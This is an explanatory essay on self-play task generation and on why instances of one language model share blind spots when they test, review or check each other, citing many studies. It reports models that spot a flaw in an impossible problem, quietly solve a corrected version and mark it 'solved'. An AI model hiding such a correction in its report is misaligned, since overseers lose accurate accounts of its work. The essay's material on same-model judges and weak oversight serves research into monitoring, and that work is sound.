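Validity is harder to check when an agent has to search databases and talk to customers. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B explore such environments and write tasks for itself. Each task came with instructions, a program to check the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. They kept a task only if the program accepted the solution and rejected all three failures.

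Very few tasks passed. In a simulated online shop, 47.7% of drafts had a checking program that ran, 9.5% also had an example solution that the program accepted, and only 5.2% also had example failures that it rejected. The example failures mattered because some checking programs accepted almost anything, even when the agent had done nothing.

Some faulty tasks still got through. One asked the agent to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which, while the checking program accepted only a particular order. The example solution passed because it relied on the generator's choice of order, a fault much like the hidden knowledge that Bercovich found in benchmark tasks.

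The gate also narrowed the range of difficulty, measured by the length of the example solutions, for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a 70-billion-parameter one. Longer solutions give a weak model more chances to make a mistake, so the gate may have removed some of the smaller model's hardest tasks.

Training on the accepted tasks raised the model's average success rate on separate tests from 12.0% to 23.5%. Zhou, Levine and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed, so it never learned to defeat the solver. As in the bug-repair experiments, much of the benefit seems to come from having valid tasks to train on, whether or not the generator is pushed to make them harder.

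### Long runs and needlessly complicated problems

Filtering out faulty tasks doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They began with 3,323 target problems. For each one that the solver hadn't yet proved, a generator wrote a related but simpler problem as a stepping stone. The generator and solver started from the same model but trained separately, so they gradually became different models.

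The generator earned nothing for problems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, harder problems earned more. When this was the only reward, the generator eventually learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of its conclusions had the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% in the target problems. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these statements, but practicing on them helped it less with the target problems.

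To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which is a frozen copy of the starting model with some extra training to produce scores in the right format. The Guide scores each generated problem on how relevant it is to the target and how cleanly it is written, and the system multiplies this score by the difficulty reward. With the Guide, the generated problems stayed about as long and complicated as the targets.

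Bailey and colleagues estimated the final solve rate after long training by fitting curves to the share of targets solved so far. The curves level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is small, since the estimate varied by about 1.1% when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The estimated gap over ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets was larger, at 7%.

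Other changes did more harm than removing the Guide. A generator with fixed weights helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote. A generator that didn't see the unsolved targets wrote many difficult problems, but the solver ended up no better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Learning also stalled when the solver's answers became too uniform. Under one common training method, the solver either proved a problem on every attempt or never proved it. The generator got no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from.

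### Whether the boundary moves

A solver learns mainly from attempts that succeed, so training starts by making solutions it can already find more likely. Whether the model can also solve more tasks after training depends on how many attempts it is allowed. In the tool-use experiments, the trained model had a 23.5% success rate on a single attempt, below the original model's 27.9% within four. The single-attempt gain could therefore just be greater reliability. But the trained model reached 41.3% within four attempts, so it also outperformed the original when both had four. The original model might have reached 41.3% with more attempts, but Zhou, Levine and colleagues stopped at four.

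The theorem-proving results are stronger evidence that practice on suitable intermediate problems can help a model solve some problems that had looked like blind spots. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unsolved after about 1,200 attempts at each. Self-play with the Guide solved almost 10% of them. It used about twice as many attempts in total, some of them on generated problems, so the extra computing may explain part of the difference. But self-play was also ahead when both methods had made the same number of attempts, and it did better than repeatedly sampling the original model.

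*SPICE* offers evidence that the generator's range can change too. Liu, Jin and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and tested them against an early version. The early solver answered 55% of the early generator's questions but only 35% of the final generator's. The final solver answered 85% of the early generator's questions. Training had therefore produced harder questions as well as a better solver. We can't infer from these results how much the final model's G and S overlap, because the generator was rewarded for writing questions near the limit of the solver's ability.

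Self-play most clearly moved the boundary shared by generator and solver when the loop included material from outside the model, such as documents or human-written theorems. A Python interpreter alone also produced large gains, but they didn't last. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictly gated run, fewer than 1% of the generator's tasks entered the training set, mainly because so few were at a suitable difficulty, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the older tasks. A model with only its own ideas to work with seems to learn much of what lies within the boundary and then stop improving.

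## Why two instances of one model make the same mistakes

Self-play can remove some of a model's blind spots, but every instance of the trained model shares the ones that remain. A second instance still catches some of the first one's mistakes, because models also make random errors.

The weights and the prompt give each possible output a probability, and each run draws one output. On some tasks, a model usually takes the right approach but occasionally drops a minus sign or forgets a case, and another run probably won't make the same slip. On a task in the model's blind spot, nearly all the probability is on wrong approaches, perhaps because the model lacks a fact or tends to take a shortcut, so another run will probably fail too.

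### Counting coincident failures

Let θ(*x*) be the chance that one instance fails task *x*, so θ is 1 − *p* in the earlier notation. Two instances attempt the same tasks separately, with the same prompt, harness and budget.

1. On task *x*, both instances fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. The average of this over all tasks is E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

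The first term is the rate of coincident failures if every task were equally hard. The second is the increase in that rate because some tasks are harder for the model than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed this statistical model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They consider a program drawn at random from all those that programmers might write, and θ(*x*) is the chance that it fails on input *x*. A run of a language model can take the place of the program.

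Dividing by E[θ] gives the chance that the second instance fails a task the first one failed, which is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The same formula gives the effect of a validity gate, with successes in place of failures.

Here are two models that each fail 10% of tasks:

| | Random slips | Mostly systematic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 10% on every task | 100% on 8% of tasks, about 2.2% on the rest |
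| Two instances both fail | 1% of tasks | 8.04% of tasks |
| Second instance fails a task the first failed | 10% | 80% |
| Ten instances all fail | 1 task in 10 billion | 8% of tasks |

A second instance used to check the first would miss a tenth of the first's failures in one case and four-fifths in the other.

### People make the same mistakes too

Interest in coincident failures grew out of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, voting removes most errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on radar points and 15 mostly geometric conditions.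 Each version had to pass 200 test cases before running on a million random inputs.

The programs were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. In the original experiment, Knight and Leveson rejected independence of failures at the 99% confidence level, but limited this conclusion to the one application they studied. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also stresses that they examined only whether failures are independent, which is one aspect of N-version programming. Versions can still be worth combining when their failures overlap.

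*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five harnesses. Each model wrote the program once in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of the faulty programs shared a geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake occurred in all three languages and in several harnesses. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

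Each combination of model, harness and language ran only once, so these results mostly compare different models. They don't show how often two instances of one model would both make the same mistake.

### Repeated runs of one coding model

Evaluators often run one agent several times on the same tasks to see how stable its score is, and their results can also show how much its failures repeat. It helps to scale the variance by its largest possible value:

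ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ]))

If all tasks are equally hard, ρ is 0. If the model always passes or always fails each task, ρ is 1. The chance that a second instance fails a task the first one failed is E[θ] + ρ(1 − E[θ]).

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time and had mixed results on only 35. These results are the first entry in the table below. The next three entries come from *GameLogicBench* (2026), which ran each model three times on game-programming tasks. The last entry comes from *SWE-agent* (2024), an older experiment with six runs on real software issues. The last two columns are calculated from the published solve rates.

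| Model | One run fails | Second run fails a task the first failed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding agent | 80% | 93% | 0.66 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 55% | 79% | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 87% | 0.61 |
| Kimi-K3 | 65% | 82% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 93% | 0.60 |

These models failed most of the tasks, so a second run would often have failed the same ones by chance alone. ρ corrects for this and suggests that failures were a mixture of slips and systematic problems. If ρ were similar for a model that fails only 10% of tasks, a second instance would fail between 50% and 70% of the tasks the first one failed. But ρ could be quite different on easier tasks.

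In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4-mini attempted 50 software issues five times each and solved 54% on average. It failed all five attempts on 30% of the issues. If every issue had been equally hard, that figure would have been only about 2%.

*AgentLens* (2026) found a very different pattern when it ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases in every run, failed only one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16, so another run would often have avoided the failure. *AgentLens* deliberately chose a mid-range model with unstable results, but its findings still show that repeated failure isn't inevitable.

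Random differences between runs can be large even when failures overlap. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at real software issues and found that an agent's score could change by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Some randomness remained at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output.

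In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical variation between identical runs was slightly larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. A second instance can therefore produce noticeably better work than the first, even if the two share many blind spots.

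The particular model's weaknesses raise ρ, but so do broken tasks and tasks that are too hard for every current model. Replacing the second instance with another model wouldn't help with tasks that no current model can solve.

### Different symptoms with the same cause

Two instances can fail the same task for different reasons. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) looked for shared causes of failure in programs by 12 models. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of 224 contest problems, five languages and three kinds of prompt. The researchers excluded programs that failed basic tests.

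For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, they would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. The actual overlap was much higher, especially between programs by the same model. The gap between same-model pairs and pairs from different models roughly doubled on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

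This overlap made voting less useful. Voting among three programs by the same model achieved only 27% of the improvement in reliability expected if their failures were independent. Groups that included different models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%, so extra programs by the same model did little to close the gap. Asking for unconventional solutions hardly changed the overlap.

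Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs, 11 of them from one small Qwen model, failed tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, when the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Counting shared test failures can therefore understate how often programs fail for the same reason.

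These are the most direct same-model results on code, but the study didn't include the largest frontier models, and it removed problems that were very easy or very hard. It also treated all tests of the same type as equally hard when estimating chance overlap, so some of the overlap above chance comes from tests that many programs would fail.

#### Consistent but wrong answers

Agreement between instances is weak evidence that an answer is right when errors are systematic. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers to each question and looked for cases where all were wrong and had the same meaning. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but only 0.46 for these consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. They also found that reasoning before answering made errors more consistent.

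*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that such errors can survive changes to the prompt. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of cases in every set of runs. Some questions appeared ambiguous or had the wrong official answer, so these were not necessarily all the model's mistakes. Some errors also depended on the order of the answer options.

### Using a different model as the second solver

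Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to two different sources of programs. If models A and B have failure chances θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same tasks, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails. If A and B are the same model, the covariance is Var(θ), which can't be negative.

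Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of tasks, and each has a blind spot covering 8% of tasks. If the blind spots are identical, both models fail on about 8% of tasks. If half of each blind spot overlaps, both fail on 4.2%. If there is no overlap, both fail on only 0.4%, which is lower than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

A mixed pair also can't fail together more often than the average of the two same-model pairs. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, which gives

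E[θ_Aθ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2

But a much weaker second model can still be a worse choice than another instance of the first, because it may fail nearly every task the first model fails and many others.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both formulas to programs written by 14 models and to old contest entries written by people. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. Pairs of the models' programs were more reliable than single programs, but less reliable than they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

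On one problem, some pairs of one human-written and one model-written program failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On a large group of inputs, people's programs failed about 43% of the time, while commercial models' programs failed about 2.5% of the time. On another problem, the commercial models' programs had high failure rates on nearly every input, while people's programs mostly did not. Almeida and colleagues suspect that output formatting was part of the cause. People and models can have quite different blind spots, although many of the models shared one on this second problem.

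### Different models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random wrong answers.

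Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often missed the right answer.

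#### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that corrects for this.

1. For each multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*_obs. It is the chance that the models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its probabilities.
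2. Calculate the agreement expected from two unrelated models, *c*_exp. If the models give the correct option average probabilities *a* and *b*, and every question has *n* options, then *c*_exp = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).
3. Calculate CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracy would. The score is positive if they agree more often than that and negative if they agree less often. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA score is about 0.42.

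CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an older measure that compares only whether each model is right. But its chance level assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, CAPA counts the resulting agreement as similarity.

#### More capable models

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend. Wrong answer keys might explain some of it, since capable models that agreed on the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

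On code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though they still overlapped strongly between programs by the same model. They suggest that stronger models avoid simple mistakes that weaker models share. However, Goel and colleagues compared chosen answers, while Nogueira and colleagues compared failed tests, so it is unclear whether capable coding models are becoming more alike in how they fail.

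#### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation arose because similar models were often more accurate. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

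Similarity also mattered when one model was trained on another's answers. A teacher can't correct errors it shares with its student, and in tests with 12 pairs of models, stronger students improved more when they differed more from their weaker teachers. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy between student and teacher.

Both findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes these effects, researchers would need to make models less alike without changing their ability, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

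### When a shared mistake counts as a success

A test can record a shared mistake as a success if the same model supplies both the reference solution and the answer. Suppose the generator works out the reference solution, and the test simply compares it with the solver's answer:

| Reference solution | Solver's answer | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Success |
| Right | Wrong | Failure |
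| Wrong | Right | Failure |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Failure |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Success |

If the model from earlier, which fails 10% of tasks, mostly for systematic reasons, is just as likely to get the reference solution wrong, both instances are right on about 88% of tasks and wrong on about 8%. If their wrong answers always match, the measured solve rate is 96%, although the solver is right only 90% of the time. If their wrong answers match on 60% of the shared failures, the measured rate is still about 93%.

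A model with the same accuracy but only random errors would score at most 82% on this test, because its two answers would often disagree. Repeating the same errors therefore raises a model's score.

Shared mistakes can also raise a model's solve rate on its own challenges above other models' rates, even if it is no better at solving them. When the reference solution is wrong, another instance of the model that repeats the mistake passes the test, while a different model that solves the task correctly fails because its answer doesn't match the reference solution.

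Running code doesn't necessarily reveal a shared mistake. Suppose an agent writes a task about the smallest circle that contains three points, but its reference solution calculates the circle that passes through all three. The agent then runs that solution to produce the expected outputs. A second instance that makes the same mistake will pass every test, and a correct program may fail.

Tests can miss a rare error even when their expected outputs are correct. All 21 programs that failed in Ron and colleagues' million-input test had already passed 200 test cases checked against a separate reference program.

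The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when the generator has to solve its own challenge to find the answer, because a second instance may then go wrong at the same step. Building the challenge from a known answer, as in the factoring example, lowers this risk.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect between different models when they used one model, the judge, to supply the answer key for others. The key overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when the judge had made a mistake.

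## Using one instance to test, review or red-team another

A developer who wants a second opinion on a model's code can have another instance write tests for the code, review it, or red-team the first instance, which means searching for situations where the first instance behaves badly. Whether the second instance catches a mistake that both tend to make depends on what it sees and on what determines whether something counts as wrong.

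### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Suppose an online shop has these rules. A voucher takes £10 off the goods. Delivery costs £5, but it is free if the customer pays more than £50 for the goods. A model writes this program to calculate the total:

```python
def total(price, voucher):
    delivery = 0 if price > 50 else 5
    if voucher:
        price -= 10
    return price + delivery
```

The program checks the £50 limit before it takes off the voucher. Someone who buys £55 of goods with a £10 voucher pays £45 for them, so delivery should cost £5 and the total should be £50, but the program returns £45.

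The same model then writes three tests:

```python
assert total(40, False) == 45
assert total(70, True) == 60
assert total(55, True) == 45
```

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the program. The first two would also pass on a correct program, so they can't reveal the mistake. The third uses an order that the program gets wrong, but its expected total is wrong too, so the test would fail if someone corrected the program.

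The model may have put the wrong total in the test because it misread the rules a second time, or because it worked out the total from the code. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls the second possibility a "circularity of error". Its proposed method generates tests and candidate programs separately and looks for agreement between them, which should remove random slips but not a misreading that both share.

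#### What the tester sees

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing the code harms the tests a model writes. Five models wrote ten programs for each of a large set of Python tasks. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests and had the models write new tests. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program but passed on a correct one.

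Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session with only the task description. Even in a fresh session, adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by about 13 percentage points on average, nearly as much as giving the model the program alone did.

Telling the models to reason first or to check their tests afterwards did not solve the problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one such method nearly doubled the number of tests but still detected fewer faults than writing tests from the description. The difference seems to come from the expected outputs. Tests written from the description often included fewer inputs that exposed the fault, yet they detected more faults. Tests written with the code in view were more often like the third voucher test, where the order exposes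 the fault but the expected total is wrong.

Konstantinou and colleagues did not compare tests written by the same model with tests written by another, so their result shows the effect of seeing faulty code rather than of sharing weights. Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, although these were chosen to be hard to catch. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that taking expected results from the written description helped, but people still had to check those results.

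#### Tests with the model's own gaps

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues had three open models write 50 tests for each of a set of contest problems, then ran the valid tests on wrong programs that people had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of these programs, and they caught all of a problem's wrong programs for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed the models' tests easily but did much worse on the official contest tests.

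Weak tests are easy for any program to pass, so this gap doesn't prove that the tests and the solutions shared a blind spot. Ma and colleagues also found that models' errors were much more alike than people's, and that test suites built by models missed people's errors more often than models' errors. The last result seems to be evidence against shared blind spots, since tests with a model's blind spots should be worst at catching that model's errors. But a faulty program that passes every test looks correct, so some model errors may not have been counted. The researchers submitted model solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, to LeetCode, which rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

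Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value. If a single test catches a given error with average probability *p*, and the average correlation between tests is ρ, then Ma and colleagues estimate that the chance of catching the error levels off at about

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only ten independent ones and catches the error about 65% of the time.

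To remedy this, they gave the model people's correct and incorrect solutions to learn from, along with a correct program to compute the expected outputs. The resulting tests caught 91% of wrong programs overall, and caught all the wrong programs on 33% of problems, about 10 and 12 points better than earlier methods, respectively. The model still wrote the tests, but it got its ideas about what could go wrong from people.

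#### Tests aimed at known gaps

Running code can also show a model where its tests are weak. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests have a gap.

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, compared a same-model critic with one from another company. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five sets of tests for each of four Python modules. Two critics, another instance of Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then saw the surviving mutants (deliberate code changes that the tests had missed) and wrote tests to catch them. The same-model critic caught 78% of the survivors on average, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. It could therefore fill most of the gaps in the original tests once it knew where they were,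 despite sharing weights with the model that wrote them.

GPT-5.6 Terra caught about 18 percentage points more, at less than a fifth of the cost. However, much of that gap comes from a single run, and some of it from technical failures, including replies cut off at an output limit. In an earlier analysis, cut-off replies had made the other company's model look overwhelmingly better, but the advantage disappeared after Otterson corrected the limit and reran the affected tests.

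This method also assumes the original code is correct. It keeps a new test only if that code passes it, so it would discard a voucher test that correctly expected £50. The method can help tests catch bugs introduced by later changes, but it can't reveal where the original code applies the rules incorrectly.

### Reviews by the same model and by another

Unlike a tester, a reviewer has to read the code. Starting a fresh session removes the conversation that produced the code, including any reasons the first instance gave for its choices, but the code itself may still lead the reviewer to a wrong interpretation.

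*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece and then planted five errors in it, 150 in all. In the table, every reviewer except the first saw only the finished work.

| Reviewer | Share of planted errors found | Share of reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
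| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Roughly seven in ten reports were false alarms by this count, although some may have described real errors that nobody planted. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its overall score, which combines the two columns, was not significantly better than a fresh Claude session's.

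Two reviews found more errors than one did, especially when they came from different models. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the errors between them, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 57%. The benefit may therefore come largely from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models.

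On average, two fresh Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either one found. This overlap was 46% between a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session. It was 60% between a fresh Claude session and a review in the original conversation, so there is little sign that clearing the conversation changed which errors Claude noticed.

On code alone, a fresh Claude session scored higher than GPT-5.4 given the same instructions. These comparisons are fragile, though, because the records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions that Song could not check against the original output. The scoring software also searched for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct reports in Claude's reviews, many of which were in English.

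#### Reviews that rewrite the code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the final program works, which is closer to what developers want. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 LiveCodeBench problems, and each reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program.

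| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

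GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, so most of them can't have come from a blind spot shared by writing and reviewing. Not all the repairs involved the program's logic. In one case from the last row, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.5 would have done as well by solving the problem again without seeing its draft.

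Claude's review of its own code produced no net improvement, possibly because Claude had already checked its work thoroughly while writing. It took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to produce a draft. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's code instead made the results worse, because GPT-5.5 fixed no more failures and broke four times as many working programs. In one of them, it replaced a sound method with a new one that failed the hidden tests. A different reviewer helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and a weaker model reviewing a stronger one's work has few errors to fix and a lot of working code it could break. Claude working alone also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, so a developer with access to both would have gotten the best results by using only Claude.

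#### People as reviewers

Neither experiment included people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI agents. Adoption is an imperfect measure of correctness, because developers may trust their colleagues more or know which suggestions they can't ignore. Human reviewers also commented on a wider range of matters, while over 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code.

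A review agent can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects, so a team that judges it by its comments can badly overestimate how much it catches. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review agents on code changes with a known defect, and the best agent found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the defects.

Giving a person a model's review doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers with model-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had drawn the developers' attention to other parts of the code.

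By contrast, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all its tests, fix a problem, and rerun the tests at any hour, whereas the reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment could only read. These abilities help most when the tests or documents contain the right answer. In the voucher example, an agent that reran the three existing tests would find nothing wrong.

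### Finding a fault, fixing it and reporting it

A checker that can fix every fault in a piece of code may still fail to notice some of them. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong et al., 2026) tested these abilities separately by planting 19 to 27 small bugs in each of 50 game levels. In one version of the task, the agent received a list of every bug. In the other, the prompt described only matters of taste, such as odd artwork, and told the agent to find the remaining faults itself. Automated play then checked whether each bug was gone and related features still worked.

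For many agents, finding bugs was much harder than fixing them. With the full list of bugs, the 17 combinations of model and harness scored within about 13 points of one another. Without it, the spread grew to about 38 points. Claude Opus 5 lost only 7.6 points when it had to find the bugs itself, while Tencent's Hy3 lost 32.8.

Models left some problems unrepaired even after noticing them. On one level, Claude Opus 4.8 found suspicious behaviour but dismissed it as intentional, and its score fell from 100 to 59.3. GLM-5.2 found a group of enemies that no longer worked but left it alone because it interpreted its instructions as requiring minimal changes. A developer can fix the second problem by telling the reviewer to report everything it finds, including things it isn't allowed to change.

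The bugs in these games were artificial, and the agents had not written the code. A model checking its own work could do worse, because it might repeat the interpretation that led to the bug, or better, because it understands the design. The results suggest that when a person notices a symptom, it makes sense for them to report it and leave the repair to an instance. An instance may need only the report "Delivery was free on my £45 order" to repair the voucher program.

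#### Faults that a checker notices but doesn't flag

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) found another gap, between noticing a fault and reporting it. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other contained a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

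In one impossible problem, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads would lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm below that end's starting point. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, calculated the answer for a beam that lifts, and marked the problem "solved".

The stronger models, Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw and then answered a corrected version of the problem. Five of those 11 replies mentioned the correction only in the body, so software that read only the structured fields would have missed it. Older models more often missed the flaw. On 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made a calculation that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion.

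Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" as the alternative to "solved" and asked them to name the defect. Three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

The models in this study were solving problems, not checking another instance's work, but the same thing could easily happen in a review. An instance reviewing the voucher program could remark that the £50 limit "presumably applies to the amount paid", correct the line, and report that the code passes. The developer would get a working program without learning that the first instance misread the rules and may have done so elsewhere. The developer would learn this if the reviewer had to report separately what was wrong, what it changed and whether the original was acceptable.

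### Red-teaming a copy

In red-teaming, one instance again writes challenges that it hopes a copy will fail, but here failure means bad behaviour, such as hiding a mistake from a user, rather than a wrong answer. The process usually runs as follows:

1. A person describes the behaviour to look for.
2. The tester writes a situation in which the behaviour might appear.
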